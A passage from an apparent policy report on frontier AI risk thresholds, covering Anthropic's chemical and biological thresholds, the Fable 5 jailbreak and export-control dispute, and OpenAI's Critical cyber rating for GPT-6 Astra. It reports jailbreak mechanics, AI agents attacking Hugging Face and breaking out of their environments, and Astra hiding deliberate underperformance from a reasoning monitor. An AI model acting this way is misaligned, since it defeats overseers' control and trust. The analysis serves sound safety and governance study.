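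Neither account gives enough detail to compare the result with UK AISI's. Outsiders don't know how many systems "almost all" refers to, what access the model started with, whether people guided it or whether defenders tried to stop it. Without knowing how long a human team would have taken, they also can't estimate uplift. The claim is good evidence that officials took the model seriously, but very weak evidence of how well Mythos could attack a defended network.

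### Outside assessors and public criteria

In the Federation of American Scientists' October proposal, Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA director shouldn't both set the standard and judge models against it, because nobody with the right expertise would be in a position to catch errors. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors, which would provide a check while keeping the benchmark secret. Her examples include centres run by MITRE, Carnegie Mellon University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

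Contractors run these centres, but the centres depend on federal money and have long-term relationships with the agencies that support them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) lists independent, objective technical advice among their intended benefits. The centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, so they could examine the classified tasks. The assessors would report to cleared agencies, which would still make the final decision. Liu compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

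She emphasises that the centres don't take money from the developers they would assess, which is a real advantage over many private testers. But they would be less independent of the NSA, because it belongs to the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and sponsors several of the centres she names. The assessors would probably still report a faulty test network or a badly chosen sample, since such errors cause little embarrassment. They might be slower to object if the director set the threshold for political reasons. A centre sponsored by another department, such as one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, would be a safer choice.

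An extra assessor would also take time. Liu considers this manageable, but if the assessment has to fit within the 30 days, it will leave less time for the tests. Assessors could save most of that time by checking the benchmark once, before anyone uses it, and then reviewing only borderline results.

Her second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does and written in consultation with the NSA and CISA. This would be easier to adopt. The government says it withholds the partners' names because it derived them from companies' confidential customer lists, and that reason doesn't apply to the criteria. If the criteria were public, a rural hospital or an open-source project could find out whether it qualifies for early access and what it would have to do. Protect Democracy argues that independent developers currently seem to have no way to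 become partners.

Some members of Congress would go further and take the leading role away from the intelligence agencies. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". In the bill text from Trahan's office, *The Frontier Act* (2026), licensed outside bodies would assess whether the largest developers' safety plans, governance and risk monitoring were adequate. The bill defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, starting at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, so it could cover dangers that a hacking benchmark would miss. But the assessors would review companies, so someone would still have to check the NSA's test.

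## Deciding whether a chemical or biological threshold is crossed

The US government has a threshold for hacking ability but none for help with chemical or biological weapons. Developers set their own thresholds for such help, test their own models against them and decide whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed record of these decisions, which shows how hard it is to decide from scores and expert opinions whether a model has crossed a threshold.

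### How a threshold creates an obligation

A capability threshold is a level of ability, written down in advance, at which stronger safeguards or limits on release are required. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief on biosafety describes such thresholds as covering abilities that may pose unacceptable risks "absent effective mitigation measures". A developer can therefore release a model that has crossed a threshold if its safeguards are good enough.

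A developer defines a threshold by describing an actor and a harm. It tests whether a model could help that actor cause that harm, decides whether the results show that the model has crossed the threshold, and then applies the safeguards it promised. Deciding is the hardest step because the threshold is written in words, while most tests produce scores. Anthropic chooses a score it considers notable for each automated test, but it treats reaching that score as only one piece of evidence that the model has crossed the threshold.

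Anthropic originally wanted a more mechanical rule. According to the version history in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the first version, from September 2023, relied on tests specified in advance and a sixfold buffer, so that the tests would give warning well before further training could bring a model to the dangerous level. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024, arguing that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious. In its list of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence.

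The 2024 version required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold to have weaker protections. If they couldn't, the company would treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

Today Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The policy is voluntary, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on one of the system cards, calls the policy's promised responses soft commitments. California law now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes the promise harder to ignore. But the law lets the company choose its own thresholds and judge its own models.

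### What three developers require

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026) with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| Threshold | Actor | Harm | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Classifiers, controlled exemptions for trusted users, continual red-teaming, security against theft |
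| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to COVID-19 | Equally strong protections over a wider range of uses, and policy advice on the most worrying routes |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Known biological or chemical threats | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or a model that can run the laboratory work without people | Highly dangerous novel threats, or regulated ones if the model works alone | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |
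| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | A safety argument that company reviewers accept before release, and stronger security |

Anthropic and OpenAI set similar thresholds. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, which compares the companies' 2025 thresholds, describes a lower threshold for helping novices get dangerous weapons and a higher one for helping experts develop new threats.

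Differences in wording could still lead developers to different answers about the same model. Google DeepMind refers to expected harm, which depends on both the chance of an attack succeeding and the damage it would do. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold requires only that a model can "significantly help". OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's CB-2 uses those available in 2023 as the baseline.

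Anthropic also recommends more for the industry than it commits to doing itself. Its policy lists the company's own plans beside recommendations for all frontier developers, which describe what it thinks would keep catastrophic risk reliably low. For CB-1, it expects to meet the recommendation. For CB-2, it recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably, which would probably mean security at around the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic does not say in its own CB-2 plan that it expects to meet that standard, so it could release a CB-2 model, follow its plan and still fall short of its recommendation.

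### Protecting Claude Opus 4 without an answer

Anthropic first used its stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4. They combined classifiers and other limits on misuse with tighter security for the model's files. The threshold that required them was close to today's CB-1 but also covered nuclear and radiological weapons.

Anthropic had run uplift trials, expert red-teaming and many automated tests, but had neither established nor ruled out that Opus 4 gave the level of help described in the threshold. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company describing its decision as "a precautionary and provisional action".

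This was a sensible way to handle an unclear result. Suppose that safeguards cost $c$ in money and lost usefulness, and would prevent an expected harm of $H$ if the model really had the dangerous ability. If the probability that it has the ability is $p$, the safeguards are worth having when

$$pH > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{H}.$$

If $H$ is 20 times $c$, any probability above 5% that the model crosses the threshold is enough to justify the safeguards. A developer should therefore add them even if it is 80% sure that the model is below the threshold, because a 20% chance of crossing it remains.

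OpenAI reached a similar decision two months later. It rated ChatGPT Agent High for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated GPT-5 the same way in August 2025.

The drawback of precaution is that nobody has to settle whether a model has actually crossed the threshold. In September 2026, sixteen months after Opus 4, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether its newest model passed CB-1. It treated the model as having CB-1 abilities because the model was generally more capable than earlier ones it had treated the same way. Anthropic also says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the necessary protections are already in place. That leaves more time for harder questions, but it leaves governments without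 a clear finding that they have good reason to want.

*Smokey, this is not 'Nam, or already over the red line*, a critical essay, argues that no clean public measurement shows when models began to give novices dangerous help. This is correct, and the mixed results of the human trials help explain the gap. The essay also accuses companies of ignoring chemical weapons, which is an overstatement in Anthropic's case, since it had chemists test both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic's automated tests are nearly all biological, so a single label for "chemical and biological" ability is based on much less evidence about chemistry than about biology.

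### From yes-or-no thresholds to levels of risk

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0, Anthropic argued that this commitment could backfire. If a careful developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

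Anthropic kept its thresholds but now relies on them less. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report covering all its public models, in which it estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The system card for each new model then describes how that model changes the assessment. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed this way, with less emphasis on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

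There is a good case for this change, because a yes-or-no label can hide shifts in the estimated risk. *CB Threat Models*, another unofficial summary of the same card, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 and called the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". In September, when the CB-1 label was effectively the same, Anthropic referred to its August risk report and described the risk in this category as "low, but still not negligible".

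The new approach also makes it easier to justify a release by pointing to competitors. But if an argument about competitors' actions plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must approve the risk report, and Anthropic must publish an analysis of its competitors. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

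### A revised threshold, then a closer call

On May 26, 2026, Anthropic revised CB-2 in version 3.3 of the policy. According to *CB Threat Models*, the threshold previously covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts, to make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes like COVID-19. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for expertise whose scarcity is now a barrier.

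Footnotes in Anthropic's policy add detail to the new test. The team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top international programmes. The specialists whom the model would have to replace number perhaps in the hundreds. The team would also have to be able to complete every step from design to use, including checking that the weapon works.

The revision lowered the harm required to cross the threshold from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable or worse, so more weapons now count. But it raised the level of help required. A model must now be able to replace a team's chief scientist, whereas before it only had to help the team significantly, as a research assistant can.

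The higher standard for help soon mattered in Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5. In the model's June system card, Anthropic judged that it had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to what the old wording required. Whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold depends on how damaging the resulting weapons could be, which Anthropic's statement does not specify.

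Anthropic responded to its doubts with unusually broad restrictions. It released the same model in two forms, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted users, and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated actors can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably still have offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which a capable model could speed up.

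The blocks also stopped many legitimate users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August. It continued to bar dual-use work, which can serve good or harmful purposes, in fields such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that most of the original blocks had covered work Anthropic did not consider especially dangerous. The company had chosen to start too strict and loosen later, which is safer when a model's abilities are uncertain.

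### Why Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2

The joint system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 1, explains the reasoning in more detail. The automated results alone would have been fairly strong evidence that the model was approaching CB-2. On Dyno's RNA task, it scored above the 75th percentile of human participants in both prediction and design, and one of its eight prediction attempts beat the best participant. On the harmless-virus task, it predicted from its own knowledge which altered shells would assemble, and did better than a standard specialised model. Both results exceeded the level Anthropic considers notable.

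Experts who worked with the model were less impressed. They scored its uplift from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, and nobody gave it a 4. The biologists' median score was 2, which meant help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The experts considered most of the scenarios they developed with the model feasible, so the low uplift scores suggest that much of what made the plans good came from the experts themselves.

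Anthropic identified four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying:

- **Ideas:** The model combined and extended published work well but rarely proposed anything reviewers thought was new. It kept returning to the same design however they prompted it.
- **Strategic judgement:** It built on whatever framing the user supplied, offered overly optimistic plans and missed how errors accumulate over a long project.
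- **Use of the literature:** It almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misrepresented what real papers had found.
- **Technical calibration:** It gave unhedged estimates and wrote plans that ignored limits on space and staff.

Better prompting and supporting software reduced some of these problems, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

This reasoning fits the revised wording of CB-2. A team with money and well-trained scientists can already search the literature and run analyses, but it lacks the specialist who knows which idea is worth a year's work. The testers found the model weakest at roughly this kind of judgment.

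The case has some weaknesses. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, and the team in the CB-2 scenario might well include such people. Generalists also came close to matching specialists in the crop-protection exercise. A model with poor judgement could be enough for a team that has good judgement but lacks one particular kind of knowledge.

Most of the human testing also used an earlier snapshot of the model with its safeguards removed, not the final version. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were more pronounced in the snapshot, though it saw similar ones in the final model, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. If the snapshot was less capable, the test results would make the released model look safer than it is.

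The number of experts was also small. If a third of qualified chemists would rate a model as equal to a world-leading expert, a panel of three would have about a 30% chance of including none of those chemists, since $(2/3)^3 \approx 0.30$. Outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below CB-2, but they wanted more experts.

Anthropic acknowledged that it held its conclusion "with some uncertainty" and kept the expanded restrictions on dual-use biology that it had introduced with Mythos 5. The evidence suggests that the threshold was probably not crossed, and the remaining uncertainty is a good reason to keep those restrictions rather than relax them.

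### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses.

Anthropic nevertheless gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, had launched in July with only the ordinary ASL-3 protections used for Claude Opus 4.8. Both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are labeled CB-1 but not CB-2, so Anthropic was evidently responding to a finer measure of ability than its thresholds provide. It has not written down how capable a model must be on that measure to get the extra safeguards.

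Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one version for the public and another for verified organisations. The company again found that the model was below CB-2. In the exercises on viruses and rare earths, 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes. This is consistent with the finding, because the model still misjudged which technical details mattered, and saving a team weeks of work is different from supplying a rare insight the team lacks.

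Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but describes the assessments as "a function of vibes". He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' failures, and he doubts that Anthropic's method will identify that moment in advance.

A process that compares each model mainly with the previous one could miss a gradual increase in ability. If each model were 10% better than the last on some scale, seven releases would almost double the ability, although no single system card would describe a large change. Anthropic's definition of CB-2 guards against this in principle, because it refers to a fixed standard. But experts find it easier to judge whether a model is better than its predecessor than whether it equals someone they have never worked with.

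### Whether doubt favours "not crossed"

Critics argue that when evidence is uncertain, developers tend to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold. A developer needs positive evidence of a rare ability before it can say that a model can replace a world-leading specialist. Too few experts, weak elicitation and a poor test version of the model all make that evidence harder to find. Unless the developer corrects for this, less thorough testing will make its models look safer.

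When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed CB-1, it acted as though the model had, but when it was unsure about CB-2, it concluded that the model had not. The policy's wording has also moved away from assuming that a threshold has been crossed when the evidence is unclear. In 2024, staff had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to discuss whether it believes a threshold has been crossed, and no longer specifies what follows if the answer is unclear.

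The company's best reply is that it applied the expanded biological protections to Mythos 5 and its successors without first classifying them as past CB-2. These protections resemble what its policy would require for a model that had crossed that threshold. The company can also point out that excessive caution harms legitimate users. When Fable 5 refused almost every biology question, it blocked people studying diseases as well as anyone trying to cause one. If developers treated every unclear result as a crossing, they might face more pressure to weaken the response that a crossing triggers.

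That reply is fairly strong for misuse through the company's own products but weaker for theft, because classifiers on a public service don't stop someone who has stolen the model's files and runs them elsewhere. CB-2 is the threshold at which Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt much better security. If a model were found to have crossed it, the company would also be committed to identifying the most worrying routes to a weapon and sharing its advice with policymakers. These are the main practical reasons the label matters, and they favour erring towards "crossed".

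*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes a partial solution. It argues that many decisions already fall in a grey area below the highest thresholds, as the Mythos 5 restrictions show. Developers would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, based on how much a model eases particular bottlenecks. One level might concern choosing a promising design, and another spotting errors in an experiment.

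Google DeepMind's framework already has something similar: early-warning tests with alert levels set below the threshold, so that the company has time to prepare a response. With intermediate levels, someone would still have to judge when a bottleneck had shrunk enough. But outsiders could predict what a developer will do next, and a long series of small gains would be less likely to pass without consequence.

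Planning a response in advance matters more for biology than for hacking. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous biological ability is harder to observe and measure, so a sudden alarm could provoke an improvised response like the export controls that cut off two Anthropic models in June. A warning level with an agreed response would give officials an option between ignoring a worrying result and shutting off a model.

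### Whether thresholds move as models approach them

Critics can reasonably be suspicious of the timing of Anthropic's revisions. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, the company narrowed the security half of that standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic then revised CB-2 in May 2026, the month before it described Mythos 5 as a close call.

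Anthropic has given reasons for both changes. In 2025, it argued that the main danger from novices came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. That is persuasive for a threshold about novices. For the 2026 change, it says the new wording "better" tracks the threat it is worried about. This also has some merit, because the old CB-2 covered only weapons far worse than COVID-19, and few people would want a developer to disregard a weapon as bad as COVID-19.

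Anthropic's more general defence is that nobody knew in 2023 what the right thresholds would be, and that a company that refused to revise them would be stuck with bad tests and outdated assumptions. In its policy, Anthropic now admits that it cannot specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This is a direct but unsatisfying answer to Mowshowitz's complaint that he doesn't know what result would trigger CB-2.

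The board must approve revisions in consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic publishes each new version of the policy, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. The Anthropic risk report of August 2026 also has a section on the revised CB-2. The company promises to try not to lower a goal in its safety roadmap simply because it can't meet it, but it makes no similar promise about redefining a threshold that a model is about to reach.

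None of this shows that Anthropic changed CB-2 so that Mythos 5 would fall below it. The revision made the threshold stricter in one respect and looser in another, and the company restricted the model heavily even though it judged the threshold uncrossed. But outsiders can't rule that motive out, because they have only Anthropic's verdict under the new wording. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt with little effort if, whenever it revised a threshold, it judged the next major model against both the old and the new wording and published both results.

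## Release decisions based on hacking ability

Delaying a model's release can do more good with hacking than with biological weapons, because a model that can find a way into a network can also help the network's owner find and repair the same weakness. If defenders get the model first, they will have fixed some of the flaws it could exploit by the time attackers have anything as capable. Much of the argument over recent releases is about how long that head start lasts and who should get it.

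### What a developer can do

A developer with a dangerous model has roughly four choices, and it can combine them by treating different users differently.

| Choice | What it protects against | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the model back | Misuse by anyone outside the company, unless they steal the model | Defenders can't use it, and the company earns nothing from it |
| Give it to vetted defenders first | Misuse by the public while the chosen group fixes flaws | Everyone else waits, and an attacker might take over a vetted account |
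| Release it with classifiers that hand risky requests to a weaker model | Misuse by people who can't get past the classifiers | Legitimate security work gets worse answers |
| Release it fully | Nothing | Attackers get the model on the same day as defenders |

A model that is held back from release can still cause harm while its developer uses it internally. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on unreleased models. Full release is hardest to undo when the developer publishes the model's files, because it can't recall the copies.

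### Cyber thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking. A model is High if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

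As with biological risks, a High model needs strong safeguards before release. For a Critical model, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards good enough for that level.

Anthropic has relied less on formal cyber thresholds. Its February 2026 risk report did not include hacking among the four priority risks. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its second cyber tier, which describes a model that can run operations entirely by itself, develop new attack capabilities and adapt to stay inside a network. It restricted the model anyway, much as it added biological safeguards to models it placed below CB-2. Its decisions so far have been cautious, but outsiders can't predict them from its thresholds.

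### Mythos Preview goes to defenders only

In spring 2026, Anthropic gave selected cyber defenders controlled access to Claude Mythos Preview through a collaboration called Project Glasswing. It never offered the model to the public. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes the project as an attempt to give defenders an advantage.

The model was well suited to this because it was better at finding flaws than exploiting them in XBOW's tests, and defenders mostly need to find flaws. Vetting also works without a perfect classifier, because the developer relies on who the users are and can let them ask dangerous questions.

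The drawback is that the chosen organisations can fix only what they control. If a large software company fixes a flaw in its product, its customers are still exposed until they install the update, and attackers can study the update to find the flaw. A small hospital outside the programme gets no early warning and may be among the last to install the update.

OpenAI made a different choice with GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview's first result on UK AISI's small network. OpenAI made the model publicly available with safeguards. Evidently, neither company based its release decision on the range score alone.

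### Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for vetted users

In June, Anthropic tried to give the public most of a stronger model's abilities, but not its hacking ability. It released the model to vetted users as Mythos 5 and to the public as Fable 5. Fable 5 had classifiers that passed risky requests in chat to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so it performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks.

This is better for legitimate users than a refusal, because they still get an answer. But the classifiers were broad, and at launch they affected about one request in 20, almost all of which must have been harmless. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which it admitted was a real drawback for them.

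Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company did not think any developer could prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic wanted these safeguards to limit jailbreaks to ones that either worked only for particular requests or took a lot of resources to develop, and it relied on monitoring to catch successful attacks quickly.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose an intrusion needs five separate answers that only the stronger model can give, and each request has a 10% chance of slipping past the classifiers. If the chances are independent, all five get through with probability

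$$0.1^5 = 0.00001,$$

or one time in 100,000. A universal jailbreak, which works for almost any request, would let all five through together. A narrow one might unlock a single step and leave the attacker stuck at the next.

Before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. That is good evidence that one was hard to find, but far more people could look once the model was public.

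### The export-control order of June 12

Anthropic released both models on June 9, according to the company timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, it received a Commerce Department directive barring every foreign national from using them. Kahn (2026) reports that the ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad and included Anthropic's foreign employees.

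Americans could legally have kept using the models, but the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. So Anthropic shut both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

Business customers would have faced the same difficulty. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could make an illegal export if a foreign employee used an internal tool or automated agent that sent requests to one of the models.

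The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. CyberScoop attributes the officials' alarm to a threat intelligence report in which Amazon claimed to have jailbroken the model to access its cybersecurity capabilities.

### What evidence supported the order

The government does not appear to have published any test results to support the order. Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. Most of what the public knows about the technique therefore comes from the company.

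Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique identified a few known, minor flaws. It said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. If so, the demonstration showed almost no uplift over what an attacker already had. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases if it became the general standard.

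The government had a more reasonable argument than the demonstration itself. Someone had found a gap within three days of launch, so there might be others, and a skilled attacker could combine several narrow gaps. Anthropic's June system card gave this worry some support. UK AISI had needed only a few hours to get Mythos 5 to answer a single offensive request, and two days to extend its method to longer tasks. But the government had helped test the safeguards before launch, and officials did not explain what they had since learned that changed their judgement.

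Nationality was also a poor test of who was dangerous. The order cut off foreign defenders but did not cover American criminals, for whom a jailbreak works equally well. Export controls let officials act within hours, but they are designed to keep technology from foreigners and are badly suited to fixing a faulty safeguard.

On the public evidence, the order was out of proportion to the danger. Officials may have had secret evidence of a greater danger, but the way they ended the dispute makes that less likely.

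### How access returned

On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while the restrictions on Fable 5, the weaker model, stayed in place, according to Fortune (2026). There is a logic to restoring the stronger model first, because a jailbreak matters less when the developer already trusts the user with the information it would expose.

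The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to block the technique Amazon had reported. CAISI had first reviewed the safeguards and stress-tested the new classifiers, according to Paubox, an email security company.

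If one filter was enough to make Fable 5 acceptable, the danger was probably about as narrow as Anthropic had said. If officials feared a broader weakness, the filter did little about it, and they may have gained more from the other terms. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these included federal testing before future releases and a shared way to score the severity of jailbreaks. A shared scale would have been useful on June 12, when the two sides had no agreed way to tell a minor finding from an emergency.

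*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes user complaints that Fable 5 performed worse after it came back with stricter filters. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the settlement but wrote on LinkedIn that it showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went, without agreed facts. She wants regular channels for government and companies to share information about threats, and warns that a system built around hacking won't help much when the next alarm is about biology.

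Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants Congress to set up the process in law, with clear rules and decisions based on technical facts. Such a process would probably have produced a better decision in June, but perhaps a slower one. Speed would matter a great deal if someone did find a universal jailbreak.

### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

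OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had promised to stop at that threshold. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1, the company's first at that level. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

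Astra's perfect score on the public benchmark ExploitBench was weaker evidence of hacking ability than it seemed, because the model could rely on memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different one from past years. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it found two flaws that nobody had reported.

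The most direct evidence came from long tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the official release's defences, so they told Astra to try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

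Irregular's tests on real products were less conclusive, because it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and its published long tests describe success against one browser and one operating system, so on a strict reading the evidence may have fallen a little short. OpenAI was right not to wait for more, because a mistaken High rating could expose systems that everyone depends on, which is worse than the delay and inconvenience caused by a mistaken Critical rating. UK AISI's later results on its hardest cyber range also supported the Critical rating.

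### Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt

OpenAI paused only part of Astra's development. After the Hugging Face attack, it began a two-week pause in some training. On August 7, it also paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Smaller-scale training continued under tighter controls, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes.

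The published framework sets detailed standards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it did not do so in time. On August 18, when Astra was already under suspicion, the company was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

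OpenAI can reply that it specified the missing safeguards through its actions in August. It encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated risky work from the internet and required alignment tests before staff could use Astra widely. It also monitored every use of the model with tools, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false.

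These measures are substantial, and a company that ignored its framework would be unlikely to have spent so much on them. But the promise was useful because it committed OpenAI to decide what was safe enough before it had a valuable model ready to release. Instead, OpenAI worked out the standard and judged its own compliance in less than four weeks, while a release depended on the result. Its leaders made the final decision on the advice of an internal safety group.

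### How the public version differs

OpenAI released Astra to the public for ordinary work, but at first only a small group of vetted testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model behaves more cautiously for accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

On a set of prompts designed to jailbreak it into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but not enough by itself. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would get at least one past Astra's refusals with probability

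$$1-0.915^{10} \approx 0.59.$$

The test left out the separate classifiers and account bans, which are partly meant to stop people from making ten attempts. OpenAI expected these safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

Safeguards against misuse don't address what the model might do on its own, so OpenAI also monitors Astra's written reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But Astra did attempt attacks on software suppliers in UK AISI's simulations, so the test evidently did not cover everything that could go wrong.

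The monitoring also has a weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. When testers told Astra to do badly on one set of questions and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for Sol. There is no sign that Astra does this without being told to. But if each new model is harder to monitor, it becomes more difficult to justify a release that depends on monitoring.

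OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, again with a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes much the same layers of protection, from isolated research environments to monitoring after release. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

### Anthropic pauses general releases

Anthropic went further at the end of November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause did not affect Fable 5.2, which had come out three weeks earlier.

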